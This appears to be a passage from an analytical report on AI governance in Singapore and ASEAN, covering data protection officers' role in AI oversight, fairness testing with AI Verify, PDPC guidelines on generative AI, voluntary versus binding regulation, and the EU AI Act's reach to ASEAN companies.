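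Data protection can also conflict with fairness. Privacy officers learn to collect as little as possible, and a cautious one might remove sex or ethnicity from the lender's records. PDPC warns that removing attributes too early can make bias harder to find. The model may still discriminate through other information, such as occupation, and the lender would no longer have the data to check. One solution is to keep sensitive attributes in a separate, restricted dataset for testing, but someone has to recognise the need for it before the lender deletes the data.

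Some AI systems use no personal data. PDPC gives the example of an airline that forecasts demand and disruptions to plan its schedule, and says its advice on data quality applies to non-personal data too. A data protection officer might never hear of a system like the airline's, although a failure could strand thousands of passengers. Data protection is a sensible place to start for a lender or an employer, whose systems make decisions about individuals, but it can miss other AI systems that need oversight.

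### Whether data protection officers have the skills

Much of a data protection officer's experience is likely to be with security. Lim (2024), in *Why DPOs Matter and How Gen AI Can Enhance Data Protection*, counted 14 enforcement cases under the PDPA by October 2024, and nearly all involved the duty to protect data. Lim, a colleague of Shepherdson's, also described a "momentary frenzy" among businesses to appoint an officer before a September registration deadline. Some of the officers now expected to oversee AI may have been new to data protection when they were appointed.

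Bias is harder to judge than it looks, even with perfect information. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans, and 800 of the men and 600 of the women would repay. If a model approves 75% of those who would repay in each group and nobody else, it approves 600 men and 450 women.

By one standard this is fair, since a woman who would repay has the same chance of approval as a man who would. But the approval rate for women is only three-quarters of the rate for men. That would fail the "four-fifths rule", a test from American employment law that PDPC describes in one of its company examples, which requires the rate for a protected group to be at least 80% of the majority's. The rule does not govern lending in Singapore, but the two standards can conflict anywhere. Choosing between them takes some knowledge of statistics and a view about what the lender owes its applicants, neither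 of which privacy training covers.

Autonomous agents add another difficulty. Nyitray argues in *Privacy governance was not built for agents* that privacy professionals could, with effort, fit earlier AI into their existing processes by examining the model and mapping its data flows. An agent chooses its steps and tools as it works, so a map drawn beforehand may be incomplete.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's "action-space", which is what it can reach and change, from its autonomy, which is how far it chooses its own steps. This distinction helps to divide the work between data protection officers and engineers. If the lender's agent can read applications but cannot alter customer records, it has a smaller action-space than one that can do both. Data protection officers already deal with who may see and change what, so they should be able to review these permissions. Engineers should check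 whether the agent follows lending policy and uses its tools correctly, and IMDA recommends testing both before deployment.

Shepherdson and Wang propose training data protection officers. Courses can teach an officer what to ask and how to recognise an evasive answer, but they are unlikely to turn a lawyer or an administrator into a data scientist. Toh reported that demand for data governance roles in Singapore rose 173% from 2022 to 2023, while data protection roles fell 35%. He concluded that data protection officers should move towards governance. The figures, which come from the company's own research network, could also mean that employers were hiring different people for governance work.

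A committee is the more realistic part of the proposal. At Mastercard, one of PDPC's examples, a council reviews high-risk AI projects, and low-risk projects go ahead without review. The chief data officer and chief privacy officer consider whether the data are suitable, the purpose is ethical and the effect on individuals is appropriate. The chief information security officer handles security, and data scientists and business teams are also members. Small firms cannot copy this structure, but they can have the data protection officer coordinate the assessment and pay a specialist to test the few systems that could seriously harm someone.

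PDPC gives the data protection officer a narrower role than Shepherdson and Wang do. It suggests that the officer could handle feedback and corrections to personal data, while a quality service manager could handle questions about what the AI inferred from that data. Of the six stages, the manager's job belongs mostly to "report" and "decide".

### What AI Verify would add

Shepherdson does not appear to have commented publicly on AI Verify. The table of frameworks that he and Wang recommend to officers lists the Model Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act, but not AI Verify or the ASEAN Guide.

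The omission matters in practice because Shepherdson and Wang tell officers to make sure that AI is fair and explainable without saying how to check. They also match six ethical principles to the stages of the lifecycle, but leave fairness out at "decide", where discrimination is the first risk they list. AI Verify has tests for both fairness and explainability. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the toolkit can estimate how much each factor contributes to a model's output and has a "guided fairness tree" to help users choose a suitable measure of fairness. The lender could run these tests at "report", before any applicant receives a decision, and repeat them later on real decisions.

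The tests still require judgement. AI Verify checks for bias only on the attributes the system's owner specifies, so a lender that names sex and ethnicity but not employment status would miss the 11% error rate among the self-employed. Its fairness tests also compare the model's output with the true outcome, which the lender does not know for people it refused. Somebody who understands lending has to choose the attributes and decide what result is acceptable, preferably before seeing the figures.

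Testing generative AI would address the first risk on Shepherdson and Wang's list, the leakage of sensitive information that users have typed in. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation run a Global AI Assurance Sandbox, where companies can test real applications. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, reports that they have expanded it to cover agents, data leakage and prompt injection, in which hidden or hostile instructions make a system misbehave. DPEX Network's *New DPTM Standards, AI Assurance Testing, Spotlighting PETs at PDP Week 2025* (2025) covered the sandbox for the company's readers two months after Shepherdson and Wang's article.

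AI Verify is weaker on data governance, Shepherdson's strongest area. The pilot version did not assess it, and the current framework has only a few checks for it. A lender would benefit from using his lifecycle to establish what data it has and whether it may use them, and AI Verify to examine what the model does with them.

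## Law and voluntary guidance in Singapore and ASEAN

Shepherdson's advice to companies mostly doesn't say what the law should require of them. His fullest public answer to that question is in *Address privacy, security risks when exploring use of AI*, an interview with the newspaper The Sun Malaysia. The newspaper's online copy is undated, but a finance blog's repost is dated 12 June 2023, which is consistent with the article calling the EU's AI Act "upcoming".

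He made three claims in it:

- Generative AI poses significant problems for privacy, security and fairness if it remains unregulated.
- Data protection laws such as the PDPA and the GDPR already apply to AI systems. Besides the duty to secure data, the rules on consent, purpose and "especially accuracy" should apply.
- No AI law can account for every scenario, so companies will also have to rely on ethical principles.

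Shepherdson wants regulation, thinks some of it already exists, and expects any law to leave gaps. He did not say what an AI law should contain or whether Singapore or Malaysia should pass one. Neither supporters of an EU-style law nor people who think guidance is enough can fairly say he agrees with them.

### What he has said since

His later articles mostly predict what regulators will do. In *5 Trends That Will Shape the Future of Data Protection in 2024*, Shepherdson (2024) expected more privacy enforcement against AI applications and called existing privacy laws crucial wherever AI processes personal data. Shepherdson, Toh and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Building the AI-Enabled Enterprise* that rising breaches would "drive mandatory AI governance", and neither article objects to binding rules.

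He was more specific about responsibility in a two-part article on agentic AI in July 2026. In *Part 1*, Shepherdson (2026) starts from a principle his company teaches about outsourcing: "You can delegate the task, but you can never delegate the responsibility". For example, a company that hires a payroll firm remains accountable for its employees' data. He applies the same principle to AI agents. People choose an agent's model, tools, permissions and limits, so "the AI decided" is no excuse.

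His example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case from 2024. A customer relied on incorrect information from the airline's chatbot about refunds on bereavement fares. The tribunal held the airline responsible because the chatbot was part of its website.

In *Part 2*, Shepherdson (2026) imagines an agent that writes a job advertisement discriminating against older applicants, which leads to a complaint and a regulator's investigation. He lists twelve questions the investigators may ask, including what goal the agent had, which version of the prompt was in use, what the logs recorded and who authorised deployment. In 2023 he had presented ethical principles as a supplement to the law. In this scenario, the company has to show the regulator what it did, and good intentions will not help much if it kept no records.

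### Was generative AI unregulated?

The first claim is too broad. Several of the dangers Shepherdson described to The Sun were already crimes, including phishing emails that imitate a relative's writing style, deepfakes used for identity theft, and "Hi Mum" messages, in which a scammer pretends to be a child who has lost a phone and wallet. AI may make these frauds easier, but a fraudster who ignores the existing law will probably ignore an AI law too. New rules could do more by placing duties on the companies that provide the tools.

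Singapore has since passed laws to fill some gaps. According to Chambers, a 2025 amendment to the Penal Code makes it easier to prosecute people who use generative AI to create entirely synthetic images of a person, or child abuse material in which no actual child appears. Another 2025 act created a civil wrong called "inauthentic material abuse", which also covers AI-generated material. These laws support the narrower claim that generative AI can cause harms that older laws did not clearly cover.

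Shepherdson's claim included fairness, but he gave The Sun no example of an AI system treating someone unfairly. The job advertisement in his 2026 article is a better illustration.

### How the PDPA applies to generative AI

The second claim has held up well. On 20 July 2026, after a month's consultation, the PDPC issued guidelines on the use of personal data in generative AI. Like its 2024 guidelines, they are advisory but set out how the PDPC interprets binding obligations (Baker McKenzie 2026).

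The guidelines are fairly strict about consent and purpose when a company uses data from its own users. Suppose a tuition company wants to fine-tune a model on its students' essays, but its privacy notice gives only "new product development" as a purpose for using personal data. Under the guidelines, that notice is too general to obtain consent for large-scale training, and the company needs what the PDPC calls an AI-specific notification. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *PDPC issues Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI* (2026), this notification must explain why the company wants the data, which data it will use and how, and how people can refuse or withdraw consent.

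Chng (2026) reports in *Singapore sets AI-specific privacy guidelines but avoids prescribed rules* that companies can choose how to deliver the notice, for instance in an app or on a web page. Her statement that organisations training generative AI on personal data "will have to" inform consumers is slightly too strong. The requirement applies when a company needs consent, which it may not if the PDPA's exceptions for business improvement or research apply.

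Consent protects people much less when developers collect data from the web. The PDPA has an exception for publicly available data, so a developer may scrape people's personal data without their consent from pages that anyone can open. If the data are behind a login or paywall, the developer must consider why the barrier exists, who can get past it, how difficult that is, and whether the same data are freely available elsewhere. In arguable cases, it must also record its reasoning. Someone who posts a CV on an open website therefore has less control over its use in training than someone who gives the same CV to a recruiter.

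Shepherdson stressed the accuracy obligation most, and it is the hardest to apply. Suppose the recruiter's chatbot looks up candidates' files before answering, and a candidate points out that her file lists the wrong degree. Once the recruiter corrects the file, the chatbot will find the right degree. But if the recruiter has also trained a model on the files, the error may remain in the model, where nobody can simply edit it. She has a right to ask for a correction, but it may be incomplete. The PDPC encourages companies to remove inaccurate data before the next training run, and suggests filtering the model's output until better technical methods are available.

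The guidelines also divide responsibility among companies. Model providers develop the models, system providers build products with them, and system deployers use those products. Most of Shepherdson's readers are deployers, who bear primary responsibility for ensuring that the systems they choose meet their obligations under the PDPA, even if a supplier built everything. This rule is close to his principle about delegation and gives his advice on checking suppliers a firmer legal basis than it had in 2023.

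The PDPA does not cover harm that an AI system causes without using personal data. Shepherdson's articles contain several examples. *Protecting Data in the Age of AI* (Shepherdson, 2023) describes New York lawyers who were fined US$5,000 over a brief that cited six court decisions invented by ChatGPT, a man in China who used ChatGPT to fabricate news of a train crash, and authors who sued AI developers for copyright infringement. The Air Canada customer complained about wrong information, not misuse of his data. An agent could write the discriminatory job advertisement before the employer held data on any applicant. Other laws, including copyright and employment law, may cover these cases.

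### Can ethical principles fill the gaps?

Shepherdson's third claim is true. The difficulty of predicting technology is a good argument for broad rules, but it does not show that the rules should be voluntary, because legislators can deal with unforeseen cases by writing general duties into law. The PDPA, for example, dates from 2012, ten years before ChatGPT, and the PDPC has applied it to generative AI by explaining what the Act's existing duties mean.

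His comparison in the interview obscures this difference. He said that companies would rely on AI ethical principles much as they already adhere to data protection principles. But companies have a strong reason to follow data protection principles, because they can be fined under the PDPA. DPEX Network's *More DPOs needed in the near future, and right now* (2022) noted that the maximum fine had risen to 10% of annual turnover in Singapore for companies with local turnover above S$10 million. No company faces a fine merely for ignoring the Model Framework.

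Critics of voluntary governance say that it depends on goodwill. Caio Machado, a research fellow at Harvard, made this point about AI companies generally in an interview with CIVICUS LENS, *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026). According to the interview's headline, without legal requirements safeguards "depend largely on each company's policies". Soon and Tan made the same point about Singapore in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), two months after Shepherdson's interview. They described adoption of the country's AI frameworks as "purely voluntary" and suggested that Singapore consider binding privacy and security requirements for companies that develop or use AI. They also suggested requirements to label AI-generated content and chatbots that impersonate people.

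Singapore treats its voluntary guidance as only a supplement to existing laws, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?* explains. Customers and regulators can also press companies to follow the guidance. Tech for Good Institute's *Assurance as Infrastructure* suggests that it could become a requirement in practice through procurement, insurance and due diligence. For example, a bank might refuse to buy software from a supplier that cannot produce a test report. The article also notes that Singapore's financial regulator consulted on AI risk management guidelines for financial institutions in November 2025.

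This answer is reasonable where a law covers the harm and the victim knows enough to complain, but it is weaker where people do not know that an AI system affected them. If an agent shows a job advertisement only to younger people, an older worker who never sees it is unlikely to report anything.

It is also weaker for companies with little reputation to protect. Voluntary information cards for chatbots, for example, were launched alongside the PDPC's guidelines, and Chng reports that Google, Meta, two banks, Singapore Airlines and the health technology agency Synapxe have committed to publishing them within 12 months. These are large organisations with a lot to lose from bad publicity. The lone developers of the clone apps that worried Shepherdson in 2023 have much less reason to publish cards.

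*A Difficult Act to Maintain*, a critical reply in Issues in Science and Technology to the magazine's article on Singapore, raises a different objection, that soft regulation is not neutral because it is a decision to let market actors build most of the infrastructure. Better enforcement of the PDPA would not answer this objection, which is about who controls the technology.

### One guide, several countries

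Shepherdson has said much more about data protection law in ASEAN than about AI law there. In November 2022, he told DPEX Network that Vietnam and Brunei would probably introduce data protection laws in 2023. All the major members except Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar would then have one, he said, and protecting personal information would "firmly become a business culture in ASEAN". Vietnam issued a decree in 2023 and passed a full law in 2025. Brunei took longer than he expected and did not issue its law until 2025.

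In an August 2023 article for The Manila Times, which his company republished as DPEX Network's *From New Regulations to Generative AI* (2023), Shepherdson called ASEAN "the hotspot for Data Protection laws" and said that people at a company event that July had seen the EU's AI and data laws as a roadmap for the region. But by December he was describing Southeast Asia's approach to AI as "business-friendly" and the EU's as stringent, without saying which he preferred.

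The December article also contains what appears to be Shepherdson's only public comment on the ASEAN Guide, which was then a draft. He wrote that the Guide emphasised cultural diversity and would serve as voluntary guidance for domestic regulation, but he gave no opinion of it.

A Singapore firm that sells recruitment software in Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam can use the guide's risk assessment template in all three countries and show the results to customers. Linklaters' *Association of Southeast Asian Nations provides guidance on AI governance and ethics* quotes ASEAN's view that the guide can help organisations "build trust among stakeholders and the public".

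LawTech.Asia argues that ASEAN governments can base their own frameworks on the guide and its 2025 expansion, and should not simply copy the EU, China or the United States. If they follow that advice, a company that already uses the guide should have less to change later.

The guide's flexibility is also its main weakness. Asian Legal Business reported in 2023 that the draft called for companies to set up AI risk assessment and governance training but left the specifics to them and to local regulators. The recruitment firm could follow the guide carefully and still not know whether the Thai and Vietnamese authorities would think its testing was enough.

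In a 2025 policy brief for the National Bureau of Asian Research, a US research institute, Trajano argues that growing risks now call for more binding regulation. Trajano recommends working out which countries are technologically ready for enforceable rules, and warns that bad actors could exploit gaps between national laws. The brief also proposes Singapore as a benchmark for the region, though it is a slightly awkward model for binding rules because it has no general AI law. In 2023, however, officials from three ASEAN countries told reporters that the EU had been too quick to regulate, before anyone fully understood the technology's harms and benefits.

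Vietnam has since gone furthest in legislating on AI. In December 2025 its National Assembly passed a general AI law, which took effect on 1 March 2026 and sets duties according to a system's risk. Thailand published draft principles for an AI law in 2025, and Malaysia was preparing an AI governance bill at the start of 2026.

### When the EU AI Act reaches ASEAN companies

Some ASEAN companies also have to comply with the EU's AI Act, whatever their own governments decide. The act applies to a company outside the EU if it puts an AI system on the EU market, or if someone uses the system's output in the EU. It covers a Singapore firm that sells CV-screening software to a German employer, and may also cover one that runs the software in Singapore and sends the employer only a ranking of candidates. It does not cover a Malaysian shop whose chatbot serves only customers in Malaysia.

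Branding also affects which company counts as an AI system's provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. The law firm Freshfields gives the example of a carmaker outside the EU that sells cars there with an AI system under its own brand. The carmaker counts as the provider, even if it licensed the AI from another company. If an Asian supplier puts its own brand on the system, the supplier can be the provider instead.

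Damazo-Santos (2024) reported in *Asean companies need to brace for EU AI Act* that experts expected larger companies in the region would have to comply with the Act. An opinion article in The Jakarta Post (2025) warned of fines of up to 7% of global turnover. That maximum applies to prohibited practices, such as social scoring, while the maximum for breaching the duties on high-risk systems is 3%.

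The high-risk duties include risk management, human oversight and controls on data quality, and cover uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, the date Shepherdson and colleagues gave in January. More than 40 chief executives of large European companies had asked for a two-year pause, according to The Jakarta Post. The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), reported that an amendment in force since 27 July had postponed the duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to recruitment, credit scoring and the other uses listed in the act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

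The Singapore recruitment firm therefore has 16 months more than Shepherdson and his colleagues told it to expect. Its German customer may not want to wait that long, because employers that use high-risk systems will have their own duties and will need documents from their suppliers to meet them.
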